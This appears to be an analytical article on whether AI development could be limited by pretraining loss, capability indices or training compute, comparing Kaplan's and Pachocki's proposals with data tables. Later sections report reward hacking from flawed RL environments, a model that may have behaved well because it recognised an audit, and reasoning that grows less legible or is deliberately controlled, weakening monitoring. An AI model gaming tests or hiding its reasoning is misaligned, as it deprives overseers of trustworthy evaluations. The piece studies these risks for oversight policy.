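The evidence that Anthropic's curve turned sharply downward in 2026, as 机器之心 describes, is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. From then to the unreleased models of September (0.231) and November (0.225), it fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. This was a little over twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as before. Comparing unreleased models with released ones slightly exaggerates the change, because the dates of the unreleased models don't include the delay before a release. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively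 flat.

Between mid-2024 and autumn 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16% (from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra) and that of Anthropic's by 15% (from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2). These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the two test sets probably have different irreducible losses. But if the companies made similar progress overall and OpenAI made most of its progress in one year, that is another reason to take gw's catching-up explanation seriously.

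Models with lower loss usually have higher index scores in this table. The internal model from August is an exception, scoring 1.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 despite its clearly lower loss. Ranking these two models by loss to set a limit would put them in the wrong order.

### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Commentators most often illustrate this with GPT-4o and o3, which have almost equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica gives these scores without naming the index. They come from Kaplan's reply, which listed the losses from OpenAI's chart alongside scores from Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI publishes its own scores, which can be used as a check.

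| Model | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

On Epoch AI's scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 17 or 18 points instead of 22, depending on the version of GPT-4o, but the conclusion is the same. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for o3 (144 to 149) and GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) don't overlap either, so o3 was almost certainly the more capable model even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

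The same is true within one company. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The timing of progress also differs between the two measures. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index had no matching change in trend. METR offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's own let models use tokens without limit, so a model can score higher by using them better while its loss hardly changes. METR thinks the contributions of lower loss and better token use to OpenAI's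 models have varied over time. It presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its reports.

This is plausible, because the loss doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own mistake halfway through a proof and start again.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 open models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on each model's release date and its base model's loss accounted for 90% of the variation in index scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

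If the same held for the leading laboratories, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap made post-training and run-time compute the only ways to improve models. Developers would then presumably put more effort into both, and progress could be faster than estimated. Halving the pace might still be valuable to people who want more time for safety work.

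### How developers could evade a limit on loss

The second drawback is that a developer can make loss look worse with almost no effect on how useful the model is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A developer could also shift half of every probability to symbols that its software always discards. Users would see no difference, but the loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. That would take GPT-6.2 Astra from 0.76 to 1.45 and make it look far worse than GPT-3.5.

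An auditor would catch tricks like these. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan worries more about ordinary technical choices that a limit would influence. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, switch to an approach such as text diffusion that doesn't minimise the usual loss, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Each choice could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, and the developer could have an innocent reason for making it.

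Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company would lose nothing by having a higher one. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to make the product worse or misreport the results, which auditors are more likely to detect. This seems to be Kaplan's most serious objection, because it applies even if loss is a perfect measure today. The losses in the 2020 and 2022 scaling studies could be trusted partly because the people measuring them wanted them to be low.

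Different companies would also need a common scale. They could report loss per byte on a shared validation set, which would remove the tokenizer problem, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data. They would have reason to argue over which text to use, since the choice can change which model looks best.

### Whether a limit would push risk elsewhere

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

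Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and a single badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Kaplan also compared four models that went through the same post-training, using an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The score fell as the pretrained model got larger and stronger:

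| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. These explanations can't be separated using only four models from one company, and results from those models don't show what would happen if a developer applied extreme reinforcement learning to a small model.

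More pretraining could also make reasoning models harder to monitor. Developers currently monitor them partly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when instructed to. Kaplan accepts these points but replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with pretraining. On balance, Kaplan considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free, though the evidence on both sides is thin.

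### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. As 机器之心 describes the proposal, developers would track a broad capability index after post-training, test internally whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain in it. The last of these relates most closely to both companies' fear of AI improving itself without human oversight.

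A developer can measure the index only after the model exists, and by then staff may already be using it for research. Two other steps address this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

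An index also has weaknesses, because benchmarks saturate and developers train towards them. The two proposals are closer than the public argument suggests. Pachocki and Kaplan both ask for loss and other measurements, and they disagree mainly over which should trigger a stop.

### Rules based on training compute

Legislators had already chosen a simpler measure, training compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 for frontier models, which carry additional safety duties, and 机器之心 describes both thresholds as current. Llama 3, at 3.8 × 10^25, would be above the European threshold and below the American one. Laboratories have also used compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called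 for new tests after each fourfold increase in *effective compute*, an estimate that also counts improvements in training methods.

A compute threshold is useful because a developer knows the figure before training starts and nobody has to agree on a validation set. But the same compute produces a better model each year. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. 10^26 operations is under three times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

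Kaplan concludes that training compute is now a much weaker indicator of capability than loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the improvement. A developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10^26 operations. It would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a rule that counts the operations in one training run would miss most of it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. This would bring more of today's models under the rules, but legislators would eventually have to lower it again if algorithms keep improving.
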